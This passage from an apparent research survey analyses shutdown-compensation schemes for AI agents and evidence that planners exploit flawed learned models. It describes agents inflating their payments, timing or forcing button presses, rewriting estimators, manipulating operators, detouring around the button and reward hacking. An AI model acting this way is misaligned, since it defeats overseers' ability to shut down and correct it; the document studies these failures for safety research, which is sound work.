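The principle also came up in the debate about indifference, under the name conservation of expected evidence. A comment on *learning values versus indifference*, another LessWrong post, concerns an agent that learns its goal from what a human says. According to the comment, the problem is that a prior probability depends on the agent's own policy; the agent's update on the human's answer is fine. For compensation, this means the equality has to hold separately for each policy the agent might follow. Two policies may lead to different average payments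 only if the agent expects the ordinary rewards from carrying on to differ by the same amount.

### Agents that search again at every step

A neural network that plans by sampling rollouts need not satisfy the equality. Suppose the payment comes from a fresh search over four plans, each truly worth 10 points. Because the search uses only a few rollouts, it scores each plan at 8 or 12 with equal probability. It returns the highest score, which is 12 unless all four plans score 8. The average payment is therefore 11.75, although continuing earns 10.

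If the planner runs the same kind of search, its own estimate is too high by the same amount on average, so the bias gives it no consistent reason to prefer shutdown. If it has instead learned from experience that the state yields 10 points and that the shutdown payment there averages 11.75, ĝ is 1.75. A policy trained on the payments would also be drawn toward shutdown. Searching over more plans would raise the payment further.

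The payment can also be too high if it covers steps beyond the end of the robot's current plan. Suppose the warehouse robot earns one point per step by delivering a parcel, and always plans 10 steps ahead. If it carries on, its plan scores 10 points. If it is shut down after step 4, it will have earned 4 points, and a payment based on a new 10-step estimate will add 10, for a total of 14. The robot appears to gain 4 points from shutdown, even though every prediction about parcels is correct. If the payment covers only the 6 steps left in the current plan, the total is 4 + 6 = 10, and the robot is indifferent again.

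The same mismatch can make the robot inconsistent over time. If it can choose when to shut down, the best moment is the last step of its plan, with a score of 20. One step later, the plan extends one step further, and the best moment moves with it. The robot might put off its shutdown indefinitely, yet still take a single chance to arrange one at step 4. Moving horizons are realistic. Holtman's 2021 paper suggests a short one as a safety feature, because an agent that plans only a few steps ahead won't invest in long-term schemes. His short-horizon agent receives no compensation, so it doesn't have this problem.

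A designer might also keep ĝ at zero by using the design of the agents in that paper. At every step, Holtman's agent builds a new planning world from the latest version of its learned model and keeps that version fixed for the whole plan. The planning world contains no learned model of the agent's own computations. If a designer calculated compensation inside such a plan, the same version of the model would supply both the value of carrying on and the payment at every future step. The next version might give different numbers, but the planner would not forecast the change, so it could not plan to profit from it.

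This protection depends on keeping the payments out of the data the agent learns from. If they arrive from outside as observations, the world model can learn to predict them, and the planner is then dealing with a separate estimator. Holtman argues that his earlier proofs extend to learning agents as long as each version of the learned model is internally consistent, but this condition does not require successive versions to agree. No published experiment appears to test compensation in a network that replans with changing estimates.

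### Compensation that counts itself

A learned estimate of V_c can also be wrong because value functions usually learn to predict all the reward an agent receives. If that reward includes compensation, past compensation raises the estimate used to set future compensation.

Suppose the estimate for B is W, and the system repeatedly replaces it with the average total from recent runs there. A run that continues earns 8, and a run that ends in shutdown earns W. The new estimate is

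(1 − p) × 8 + p × W

If W starts at 14 and p is 0.5, the 6-point error halves every round. If p is 0.9, the error is still 5.4 after one round and 4.86 after two. If the agent always triggers shutdown on arrival, p is 1 and W stays at 14, because every payment matches it.

The error can also grow. Suppose the search that sets each payment adds 1 point, as it might when it picks the best of several noisy scores. The estimate then settles at

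8 + p / (1 − p)

which is 9 when p is 0.5 and 17 when p is 0.9. When p is 1, it rises by a point every round without limit. An agent that learns to seek shutdown in B raises p, which raises the payment and strengthens the motive.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition avoids this loop because its first term counts only the ordinary reward R, so no payment is used to calculate another. Holtman's continuation value also uses the ordinary reward function without the correction. With either definition, the extra point from the search would make the payment 9 at any value of p, as long as the agent sometimes keeps working in B so that the estimate can reach 8.

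In a learned system, calculating the compensation requires a value function that predicts ordinary reward alone, while an agent that maximises its total reward needs one that also predicts compensation. In theory, the two functions agree before shutdown when the compensation is correct. But two networks trained on different targets may give different estimates, and wherever they do, the agent has an incentive to change the probability of shutdown. A designer can avoid the second network by having the agent plan with the ordinary-reward estimate alone, but training the agent on the compensation it actually receives could still restore that incentive.

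### What the claim requires

A wrong world model is not enough for a planner to inflate its own compensation; four conditions must also hold. First, the estimate used to set the payment must be too high in a state the agent can reach, or the agent must be able to make it too high. Second, the planner must forecast a larger payment than its own estimates would justify, so planning and payment must differ in their model, data, horizon or the situation they describe. Third, the expected gain, p × ĝ, must exceed the ordinary reward the agent gives up. Fourth, the forecast must be correct, or the agent will pursue a payment it does not receive.

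The weaker claim that the agent tends to end up in states where its compensation is too high requires fewer assumptions. A planner that uses the same estimate as the payment prefers states where V̂_c is high, and in some of those states V̂_c will be an overestimate. The planner's search therefore selects for inflated payments even though it has no incentive to inflate them. Training on payments can produce the same result without any planner.

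Testers could partly separate these cases by changing p, the chance of shutdown. An agent that shares the faulty estimate still goes to B when p is zero. A planner that goes to B for the payment returns to A when p falls below 1/3, and so does a policy after retraining at the lower p. A planner that merely forecasts the payment wrongly would also return to A, so testers would have to compare its forecasts with the payments it receives.

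## Ways to gain from the compensation when the model is right

An agent can have a motive to influence its own shutdown even if its world model is accurate. The cause may be how its designers defined the compensation or what the agent can change. The resulting behavior can look the same as exploiting a prediction error. To tell them apart, one can replace V̂_c and V̂_s with their true values in both the compensation and the planner's forecasts, while keeping the formula and the agent's options the same. If the motive remains, model error is not its cause.

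In state B, where the payment was 14 and carrying on was really worth 8, the replacement lowers the payment to 8. The agent then expects 8 with or without shutdown, so the motive disappears.

A tester has to replace both values together, because where equal errors in the two estimates cancel, correcting only V̂_c would give the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown.

Correcting the agent's world model would remove a motive to build a detector that works only under the model's flawed physics, but not the motive to build the device in Holtman's simulation, where the agent already predicted its world perfectly.

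### When the agent really becomes more productive

Suppose the warehouse robot finds a faster route and can now deliver 50 parcels instead of 40. The correct compensation rises from 35 to 45, and the robot's total is 50 whether or not anyone shuts it down. Someone who looked only at the compensation could mistake this for exploitation, because in both cases it rises as the robot changes its behaviour. But here the robot would have made the same change without a shutdown button, and it remains indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

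The correct compensation also rises when the true shutdown value falls, as it did when the robot left the halt code out of the cart's software. Arbital concludes that a self-modifying agent will not keep its own shutdown function for the same reason. The agent could instead plan with today's compensation even though its later versions will use a different one, but it would then disapprove of what those versions do. More accurate values would not help in either case.

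### Timing the press by what the agent has learned

An agent can also gain by choosing which situations end in a press. A comment on the forum post *Double indifference is better indifference* gives an example. An AI makes paperclips unless someone presses a button, after which it makes staples. It first receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, with each number equally likely. It may then press the button, and finally it makes up to one object per unit. Its objective gives the two goals fixed weights:

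½ × E[paperclips | no press] + ½ × E[staples | press]

The fixed weights are meant to stop the agent from caring how likely a press is. If it presses at random, both averages and its score are 5.5. It scores highest by pressing only when it sees 10, which makes the staple average 10, the paperclip average 5, and the score 7.5. (Pressing on every number except 10 scores the same.) The agent still makes only 5.5 objects on average. Its score rises because seeing a 10, which happens one time in ten, gets half the weight.

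Both averages are correct for the policy the agent follows, so the agent still has the motive under the replacement test. The example shows a failure of what Arbital calls naive utility mixing, a version of indifference that adds the two goals in fixed proportions and conditions each on the state of the button. In Arbital's illustration, an asteroid is 99 percent likely to hit the Earth, and the agent treats the probability of a button press as fixed at 25 percent. The agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then plan as though the chance of a strike were 25 percent.

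The paperclip example does not work against compensation that the agent calculates after seeing its resources. As a reply to the comment points out, an agent that has seen n units gives up the value of n staples and receives the value of n paperclips, so it gains nothing by pressing the button after seeing one number of units rather than another.

The version that Soares and colleagues analyse does have the flaw, because it fixes the compensation before the agent observes anything. In their example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score without a press is 10. The compensation raises the total after a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

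An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to destructive acts after bad news, so that its programmers press the button. It also has a reason to remove anything that would cause a press after good news, including any tendency of the programmers to press the button then. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

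Holtman stresses in a forum comment that the paper demonstrates this failure rather than just raising it as a concern. He adds that Armstrong's 2017 work has a correct design. The designs seem to differ in when the agent calculates the payment. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the agent calculates V∗(R, h) from the history just after the switch. An agent that built the arm can tell from the press that the coin landed tails, so the continuation value is 0 and the arm gains it nothing. The estimates are equally accurate in both designs, so the replacement test has to keep the formula unchanged.

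Even then, the formula has to specify what "no shutdown" means. In a second example from the same discussion, the AI builds a helper and then goes to sleep, so it never sees what the helper learns. The helper receives 1 to 10 units that can only be used to make paperclips. If it gets 5 or fewer, it presses the button and makes 42 staples instead. Otherwise, it makes 8 paperclips on average. If the compensation is based on that average, the AI expects 8 points whether or not the helper presses the button, compared with 5.5 from a helper that never presses it.

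The reply fixes this by assuming that a press has a small chance of failing to change the AI's goal. The payment is then what the AI would achieve if the button were pressed and the change failed. The button is pressed only when there are 1 to 5 units, so the payment is 3, the average of that range. The AI's total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5, so it gains nothing from the trick.

Another remedy is to calculate the value of carrying on as if something kept the button from being pressed, however the coin lands. With the arm in place, that value is 5, the same as for watching. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it ignores real correlations between the button and the rest of the world.

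One distortion remains in the corrected design. According to the same discussion, the AI will accept bets at any odds that its goal will never change. The warehouse robot would take a bet that wins it 0.1 points if it stays on and loses it 100 if it is shut down, even if it knew that a shutdown was nearly certain, because the compensation covers the loss.

### A route around the button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a system that is indifferent to shutdown once it reaches the button but may still take a detour around it. The system goes to the button, where the human can stop it, if the detour would lose it even 0.01 points, but it takes the detour if that would gain it 0.01 points, perhaps because it can put the button's parts to another use.

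This change of 0.02 points determines whether the human can get a positive average. When the detour loses points, the human can order a safe action first and a shutdown if the system disobeys, for an average of 0.9. When the detour gains points, the human cannot prevent the 5 percent of cases in which a faulty system loses them 50 points. Those cases lower the average by 2.5 points, and the human never gains more than 2, so no strategy gives a positive average.

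A system with the correct reward function would also take the detour, so the sign error in the faulty systems' reward function isn't the cause. Suppose the correct system serves a human for whom the same course of action is worth 2 points. Going through the button state gives the system 2 points with or without shutdown, while the detour gives it 2.01. Thornley describes the general pattern: if an agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, then under certain conditions any improvement to the long one will make the agent prefer it.

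The paper's alternative payment, based on avoiding shutdown, would be 2.01 here. Continuing from the button state is worth only 2, so a system in that state would rather shut down. If it can choose to shut down, going to the button and taking the detour are worth the same, so its reward doesn't determine which it picks. The paper considers letting the human break such ties but rejects the idea, because the system would then have to defer to the human wherever it could shut down, which would leave little point in giving it autonomy.

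### Changing the estimator

An agent that can alter the estimator that will set its compensation has a reason to install one with a high V̂_c and a low V̂_s. *Double indifference is better indifference* notes that the agent benefits only if its goal is going to change, and that it won't ruin the estimator completely because it will need the estimator for later decisions.

*example of double indifference* shows that an agent might even replace its own estimator to increase its compensation. The agent scores a point if a coin lands heads, but it knows that someone will change its goal to tails before the toss. It believes the coin is fair, so both goals are worth 0.5 and the compensation is zero. It can replace its estimator with one that gives heads a probability of 1. Under the new estimator, the old goal is worth 1 and the new goal is worth 0, so the compensation is 1. By its present estimate,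 the agent expects a total of 1.5 if it makes the swap and 0.5 if it doesn't.

The post then adds a favourable side bet on tails, which the agent will refuse under the new estimator. The agent still makes the swap because the extra compensation is worth more than the bet.

In this example, the agent's current estimates can be entirely correct, so replacing them with true values doesn't remove the motive. The agent makes its own model wrong, which it could do in any state, unlike a planner that exploits a faulty prediction by going to a state where the model is already wrong. The motive would disappear only if the true values continued to set the compensation after the replacement, which would mean the agent could not affect the calculation.

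Double indifference lets the agent change its estimator but removes the gain in compensation from doing so. When the agent changes estimators, a further reward replaces its future compensation with the amount that its old estimator would have given. The agent can still adopt a more accurate estimator to make better decisions. Under a first version of this reward, an agent could adopt a bad estimator to collect a reward for switching back, so the full version subtracts all later rewards of this kind. *Double indifference is better indifference* also argues that ordinary compensation is enough if the agent never expects its later estimates to differ, on average, from its present ones.

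### What exact values guarantee

Even without any of these tricks, the guarantee in *Human Control* rests on strict premises, which its Proposition 16 sets out. The paper calls a human vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, it would be better for them than letting the agent continue. The proposition has four conditions:

- Any first decision that is best for the agent's ordinary reward, given no shutdown request, leaves the human vigilant.
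- After any such decision, the agent can still obey every request the human will in fact make, which includes shutting down any machines it has built.
- Whatever the agent does, the human might request shutdown and might not.
- Whatever the agent has done, shutting down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome.

The agent also receives a penalty k if it fails to shut down on request. Compensation makes the agent make its first decision as if no request were coming, so the first condition keeps the human vigilant. The second condition ensures that the agent can continue obediently, and a large enough k makes it do so. In the proof, k must be more than twice the largest ordinary reward at stake, divided by the probability that a disobedient policy ignores a request. If that reward is 40 points and a policy would ignore one request in a hundred, k must exceed 8,000.

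The proposition guarantees only that the robot obeys requests the human would actually make. If the robot's usual operator never presses the button during stocktaking, for example, the robot could satisfy the proposition and still ignore a new operator who does. Full obedience would require it to shut down even when someone forces a request that the usual operator would not have made.

The paper also gives an example in which an indifferent agent obeys but does harm. The human is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and requests it exactly when they want it, unless the agent has manipulated them. The agent gets some ordinary reward for manipulating the human, so it does that and then follows whatever instruction it receives. Sometimes the human wants a shutdown but fails to request one, and loses 4 points. Their average outcome is −¼, which is below neutral. The first condition fails because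 the agent's best first decision doesn't leave the human vigilant.

All the agent's values are exact in this example, and it gains nothing from the compensation. It would manipulate the human for the ordinary reward alone. In the coin example, calculating the values as if the button's state were independent of the agent removes the motive to build the arm, but the paper shows that an agent using this calculation here chooses the same policy as before.

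### What better estimates could repair

Better estimates would remove the overpayment in state B and any other motive that depends on g. They would not stop an agent from taking a slightly better route around its button, neglecting its shutdown routine or manipulating its operator, and they would not protect an estimator that the agent can rewrite. Fixing those problems requires changing the payment formula, the ordinary reward or the agent's access to its own code.

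Better prediction can even strengthen the motive to time a press. Suppose the arm in the coin example has a sensor that reads the coin correctly three times out of four, and the arm presses the button when the sensor reads tails. When the button isn't pressed, the chance of heads is 0.75, so the arm is worth 7.5 points to the agent under the payment that Soares and colleagues analyse. With a perfect sensor the arm is worth 10 points, and with random readings it is worth 5, the same as watching.

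## What theory and experiments show about planners exploiting learned models

An agent can go to a state where its compensation is too high only if its planner finds one. Research on model-based reinforcement learning suggests that planners are good at finding places where a model is too optimistic. Theorists have proved that nearly every wrong model misranks some policies, and experimenters have observed planners choosing plans that work only in the model. None of the agents in this research received compensation for shutdown.

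### Two models that rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a relation between two transition models, such as the true one, T, and a learned one, T′. Let J_T(π) be the value of policy π when T governs what happens. The two models are exploitable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

States A and B from the earlier example fit this definition because working is actually worth 10 points in A and 8 in B, but the learned model values B at 14.

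The paper's main result is that exploitation is close to unavoidable. The result applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. Any two models are exploitable on such a set unless they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The result still holds if the agent may use only policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, however small. It also holds if the agent must choose one action in each state with a probability of at least 99 percent.

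The proof relies on small changes to a policy. Suppose the warehouse robot has two dials, each setting the probability that it turns left at one junction. Turning up the first dial a little adds 2 points in reality and 1 in the model. Turning up the second by the same amount adds 1 point in reality and 2 in the model. If someone turns the first dial up and the second down by that amount, the robot gains a point in reality and loses one in the model, so the old and new settings are a misranked pair.

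Under each model, a policy's value has a gradient, the direction in which that value rises fastest. Whenever the two gradients point in different directions, some adjustment raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. No such adjustment exists only if the gradients point the same way at every policy where neither is zero. The paper proves that the two models must then rank all policies identically. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and for such functions, agreement in one small region extends to the whole set of policies.

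A wrong model can be safe on a narrower set of policies. In one of the paper's examples, the environment has three states, and the policies differ only in the probability of taking one action, which is the same in every state. A model that blends the true transition probabilities with 30 percent uniform noise still ranks all these policies correctly. But other wrong models in the same example reverse part or all of the ranking, and the paper finds no general condition that guarantees safety on a finite set of policies.

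The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It proves that a misranked pair exists, but it doesn't show that a planner will choose from that pair or that the mistake will be large. The two policies' values could differ by only a thousandth of a point, which is too little to matter to a designer.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

To deal with trivial reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance, b. A misranked pair now counts only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than b points. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no such pair can exist as long as the planning horizon is at most

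H = ½ × [1 + b + √((1 − b)² + 4b/e)]

Here e is the model error, the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any outcome of a single step, over all states and actions. The horizon is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps.

If the tolerance b is 1 point and the model error e is 0.001, then (1 − b)² is zero and 4b/e is 4,000. The square root of 4,000 is about 63.2, so H is half of 65.2, or about 33 steps.

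The formula comes from the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how far apart two models can be about the value of a single policy. In its sharpest form, the limit at horizon h is

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)e)

If one policy scored more than b points above another under one model and more than b points below it under the other model, the two models' values for at least one of those policies would differ by more than b. That cannot happen while B is at most b, and H is the horizon at which B reaches b.

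The paper also gives an example in which any longer horizon would be unsafe. An agent earns 1 point per step until it enters a state where it can never earn points again. One of its two actions is safe, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to that state. The learned model swaps the two actions' risks. At a horizon of 32.6 steps, the safe action is actually worth 32.6 points and the risky one 31.6, but the model's estimates are the reverse.

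The largest possible disagreement, B, rises quickly with the horizon. With a model error of 0.001, B is 0.09 points at 10 steps, about 9 points at 100 steps and about 500 points at 1,000 steps, which is half of all the reward the agent could collect. Keeping B below 1 point at 100 steps would require a model error of no more than about 0.0001. These are worst cases, and most errors of the same size cause less disagreement.

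### From a wrong model to a wrong payment

The simulation lemma bounds the error in the continuation value. If a designer calculates V̂_c by planning perfectly in a learned model with correct rewards, the error is at most B, because the model's value for every policy is within B of the true value, and so the highest values are also within B of each other. At a horizon of 100 steps and a model error of 0.001, the compensation could be wrong by 9 points even if V̂_s were exact. The warehouse robot left its shutdown button alone only when the error was 5 points or less.

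Shortening the horizon would reduce this error, but it is safe only if the agent also ignores rewards beyond that horizon. Otherwise the compensation leaves out those rewards, and the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown.

The theorem about misranked policies applies less directly to compensation. It compares two transition models under the same reward function, but compensation is a reward calculated from the model, so changing the model also changes the reward.

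Compensation also widens the range of rewards, since a single payment can equal a whole continuation value. The paper rescales wider ranges, so if rewards run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a reversal of 1 point counts as 0.1 on the original scale. With payments as large as the horizon, the safe horizon in the worked example falls from about 33 steps to about 10.

That figure is too strict for shutdown, because it is calculated for an agent that can collect a payment at every step. An agent that receives one payment and then earns nothing more can collect at most h points in total. With that limit, a simpler version of the simulation lemma gives a safe horizon of about 32 steps, but only if the payment for each state is the same under both models, which is not the case when the payment is calculated from the learned model.

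A model can rank actions correctly and still produce the wrong compensation. Suppose it overestimates the value of all ordinary work by 50 points but values shutdown correctly. It ranks every way of working correctly, so a planner can safely use it to choose between them. But the compensation is always 50 points too high, which gives an agent that can predict it a strong motive to be shut down.

The paper's link between model exploitation and reward hacking fits the shutdown problem better. Formally, reward hacking occurs when two reward functions rank two policies in opposite orders in the same environment. The paper proves that any case of model exploitation yields a case of reward hacking. The proof keeps the true environment and constructs a second reward function, which rewards each state-action pair according to how much more often it occurs under π′ than under π. In the example with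 A and B, this function would add a point for every step in B and subtract one for every step in A.

The proof requires only that such a reward function exist, and no agent has to be rewarded according to it. A shutdown scheme, however, actually gives the agent its compensation. When someone shuts the agent down in B, the agent receives 14 points in the real environment because the model wrongly predicted 14 points from work. An ordinary planner that goes to B because of that prediction earns only 8.

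If the designers freeze the estimator, the compensation for each state is a fixed number, so the correct compensation and the compensation actually given are two reward functions in one environment. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved earlier that two such functions must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them values every policy equally. The paper derives this result again from its own theorem. A and B are such a pair when the chance of shutdown is 0.5, because the inflated compensation raises B above A.

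The two definitions also match two of the arrangements described earlier. An agent with one shared estimate goes to B through model exploitation, and an agent that correctly predicts the output of a faulty separate estimator goes there through reward hacking. The paper shows that reward hacking can occur even when no error in a transition model could reverse a ranking, so an accurate world model would not protect against a wrong payment.

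### An agent trained inside a model of Doom

The term "model exploitation" became established after David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an example in *World Models*, a 2018 paper with the same title as the 2026 survey. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player tries to survive fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. A game lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute, and an agent solves the task if it survives more than 750 steps on average.

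Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this learned simulation of the game.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters in the simulated game from firing in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent made it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither tactic works in the real game. They explain that such a policy usually visits states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller could also read the model's internal memory, which made such movements easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes the episode.

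Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the learned game more random. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Agents trained at this setting usually got the maximum score of 2,100 in the model but did worse than random play in the real game. The final agent, trained at a higher temperature, survived for about 900 steps in the model and about 1,100 in the real game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), gives the score in the model as 918.

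At the lowest temperature, the model was wrong regardless of what the agent did, so compensation based on its predictions would be too high in almost every state, and the agent would not need to look for an overpaid one. The early controller more closely resembles a planner that inflates its compensation, because its own movements caused the model to predict a long life.

At the start of a game, the final agent's model, by contrast, predicted about 200 fewer steps than the agent would really survive, so compensation based on that prediction would have been too low. The added randomness made the model harder to exploit, but it would also have given an agent that knew how long it would really survive a reason to avoid shutdown.

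### A ball that passes through its cup

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, compared planning in learned models with planning in the true simulator on five simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained the models on 500 episodes recorded from another agent at different stages of its training. The planner searched for a good sequence of actions, carried out the first part, then searched again.

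In one task, the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Given a fixed sequence of actions, the learned model predicted that the ball would bounce off the cup, so it had learned about the collision. But its predictions were unreliable close to the moment of contact, and the planner exploited this by finding action sequences for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup.

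Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it obtained. The planner rarely overestimated its reward when it used the true simulator, but often did when it used learned models. This happened most when it controlled a simulated humanoid. There it overestimated the reward at almost every step and made plans in which the body floated in mid-air. The errors were smaller in the other four tasks, where the most common difference between predicted and obtained reward was zero and the agents earned only slightly less than they did with the true simulator.

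Prediction error, the usual measure of a model's accuracy, was a poor guide to how useful the model was for planning. In the ball task, only a model with coarse time steps led to a high reward, although its average prediction error was ten times that of models with finer steps. Training models to predict longer sequences kept reducing the prediction error, but beyond a certain length the agent's reward fell.

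Using several models together, as MOPO and MOReL also do, doubled the reward in the ball task, but Lutter and colleagues conclude that this isn't enough to prevent exploitation.

A designer who audited V̂_c on ordinary behaviour could make the same mistake as someone who tested the ball model with fixed actions. The estimate might be accurate on every recorded trajectory but far too high on one that only a planner would choose.

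### Longer searches and worse plans

Planners also exploit the learned models in more recent systems, which can predict the future in a compressed form from camera images. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied three such models that other researchers had released. In each task, the planner receives an image of the goal and looks for actions that the model predicts will lead to it.

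Tian and colleagues' main planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples 300 more around those, and repeats the process 30 times. They ran the planner's current plan in the simulator after every round to see when it stopped working.

In a task called Wall, the agent has to go through a door into another room. The success rate rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted that the plans were getting steadily closer to the goal.

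Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts success but the plan fails. They define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems for which it finds a working plan during its search but ends with one that fails. The table gives this rate for thirteen combinations, along with the final plan's success rate before and after a repair they propose. MPPI, a second planner, averages its sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with better predicted results.

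| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without repair | Success with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
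| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The rates vary widely, even for the same planner and model. With DINO-WM, CEM loses about half the problems it has solved on Wall but none on PointMaze. Exploitation therefore depends on the model's errors in a particular task as well as on the search.

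The researchers traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the recorded images but only one unit in the stored positions. As a result, the model underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The model's overall error on test data did not reveal the fault. Training the model further on corrected positions reduced the adversarial rate from 52 to 5 percent.

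Another test shows that the search favours such errors more as it continues. Tian and colleagues carried out 50 candidate plans from one round on Wall and compared the predicted results with the real ones. After 10 rounds, 85 percent of a predicted difference between two plans was real on average. After 20 rounds, only 44 percent was, so the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

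The model's own predictions did not reveal which plans would fail. On Wall, using the predicted result to separate failing plans from working ones scored 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that look for unusual predictions did little better, because the predicted outcome of a failing plan looked like an ordinary scene from the training data.

The repair, called a round-trip check, tests whether a plan is consistent with its own predicted results. A small extra network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total action needed to move the agent from one to the other. If this differs from the action in the plan, the planner lowers the plan's score. On Wall, the check raised CEM's success rate from 39 to 76 percent, compared with 61 percent for a penalty based on disagreement between five models. The check did not significantly improve results for the six planners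 with low adversarial rates, and one of them fell from 67 to 52 percent.

If designers used a search like this to calculate V̂_c, a longer search could make the compensation less accurate. The search would keep finding more attractive predictions, which would raise the compensation even if the agent's real prospects did not improve. Someone who inspected the predicted future behind a high compensation value might see nothing wrong with it. The round-trip check might be able to screen the rollouts used to calculate compensation, but Tian and colleagues tested it only on plans for reaching a goal.

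### A planner whose predictions came true

Not every planner exploits its model. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, describe a planner that starts from a few plans suggested by a learned policy and improves each by following the model's gradient. They compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were "quite small", which they take as a sign that the agent may not be exploiting its model.

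They suggest this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step, which lets it correct its mistakes. A third reason may be that it searches so little. The version they tested improves five plans once each over 15 steps, which takes 75 predictions per decision, while the CEM planner they compare it with uses 120,000. That explanation fits the results on Wall, where plans got worse only after about 11 rounds of search.

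The evidence is still thin. Spieler and Behnke ran this comparison on only one task and acknowledge that models of other environments may be less accurate. Their agent's average return on the task was 147 out of a possible 1,000, so it may rarely have reached states where a model could predict high returns. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that longer horizons and more rounds of improvement sometimes worsened the agent's performance, possibly because of model errors.

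The features that protect this planner from model errors would do less to protect compensation. An agent that replans can recover from a bad prediction one step later, but shutdown compensation is given only once, based on the value the model predicts at that moment. On Wall, CEM's success rate rose to 88 percent when it could make a second plan and stopped each search after 10 rounds. Testing that agent's behaviour would suggest that the model is fairly reliable, but compensation based on a single long search could still be badly wrong.

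A short planning horizon also shifts the problem to the learned value function. TD-MPC2, one of the systems that Spieler and Behnke build on, plans only three steps ahead and relies on a learned value function for everything after that. They cite recent work showing that TD-MPC2 overestimates values. Most of V̂_c in such a system would come from the value function, so the compensation would include the overestimate however carefully the agent planned its next three steps.

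### Direct evidence about shutdown

None of these experiments tests a planner whose compensation comes from a learned model. Holtman's simulated agent responded to wrong compensation as the theory predicts, but it had a perfect model of its world. The agents in the Doom, ball-and-cup and Wall experiments exploited their learned models, but they had no shutdown button and received no compensation.

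The experiments with learned models are good evidence for the weaker claim that an agent will tend to end up where its continuation value is overestimated. The planners in Doom and Wall did so with no payment to attract them, only because the model overrated their plans. If someone had shut them down partway through such a plan and paid them according to the model, the payment would probably have been too high, unless an equal error in V̂_s had cancelled the overestimate.

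The stronger claim is that a planner would go to such a state in order to be overcompensated. The existing experiments cannot test this, because a planner would have that motive only if it forecast more compensation than its own estimates justify, and no planner in these studies had any compensation to forecast.

Researchers could test the claim with existing tools. They could add a random chance of shutdown to the Wall task, calculate the agent's compensation from a frozen copy of the faulty model, and let the planner use the corrected model and learn how much compensation shutdown brings in each place. A second agent would have the same planner, but its compensation would come from the true simulator. If the first agent went more often than the second to places where the faulty model sets compensation too high, and this difference grew with the chance of shutdown, the inflated compensation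 would be the cause. Researchers could also resume each run in the simulator from the moment of shutdown to measure how much reward the agent would have received by continuing.

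## Why the values compared at shutdown are hard to learn

The model in the Wall task misjudged movement because of a correctable fault in its training data, but compensation would be hard to calculate even from clean data. Shutdown prevents anyone from observing the outcome that V̂_c is meant to predict. V̂_c also covers a much longer future than V̂_s, and common search and learning methods inflate it. Errors that affect both values equally cancel when one is subtracted from the other, but most errors from these sources mainly affect V̂_c.

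### Outcomes that shutdown hides

If someone shuts the warehouse robot down at noon, it never makes its afternoon deliveries, so nobody can compare the compensation with what those deliveries would have earned. Each run shows either what the robot earns by continuing or what it earns by shutting down. V̂_c therefore has to come from runs in which nobody pressed the button.

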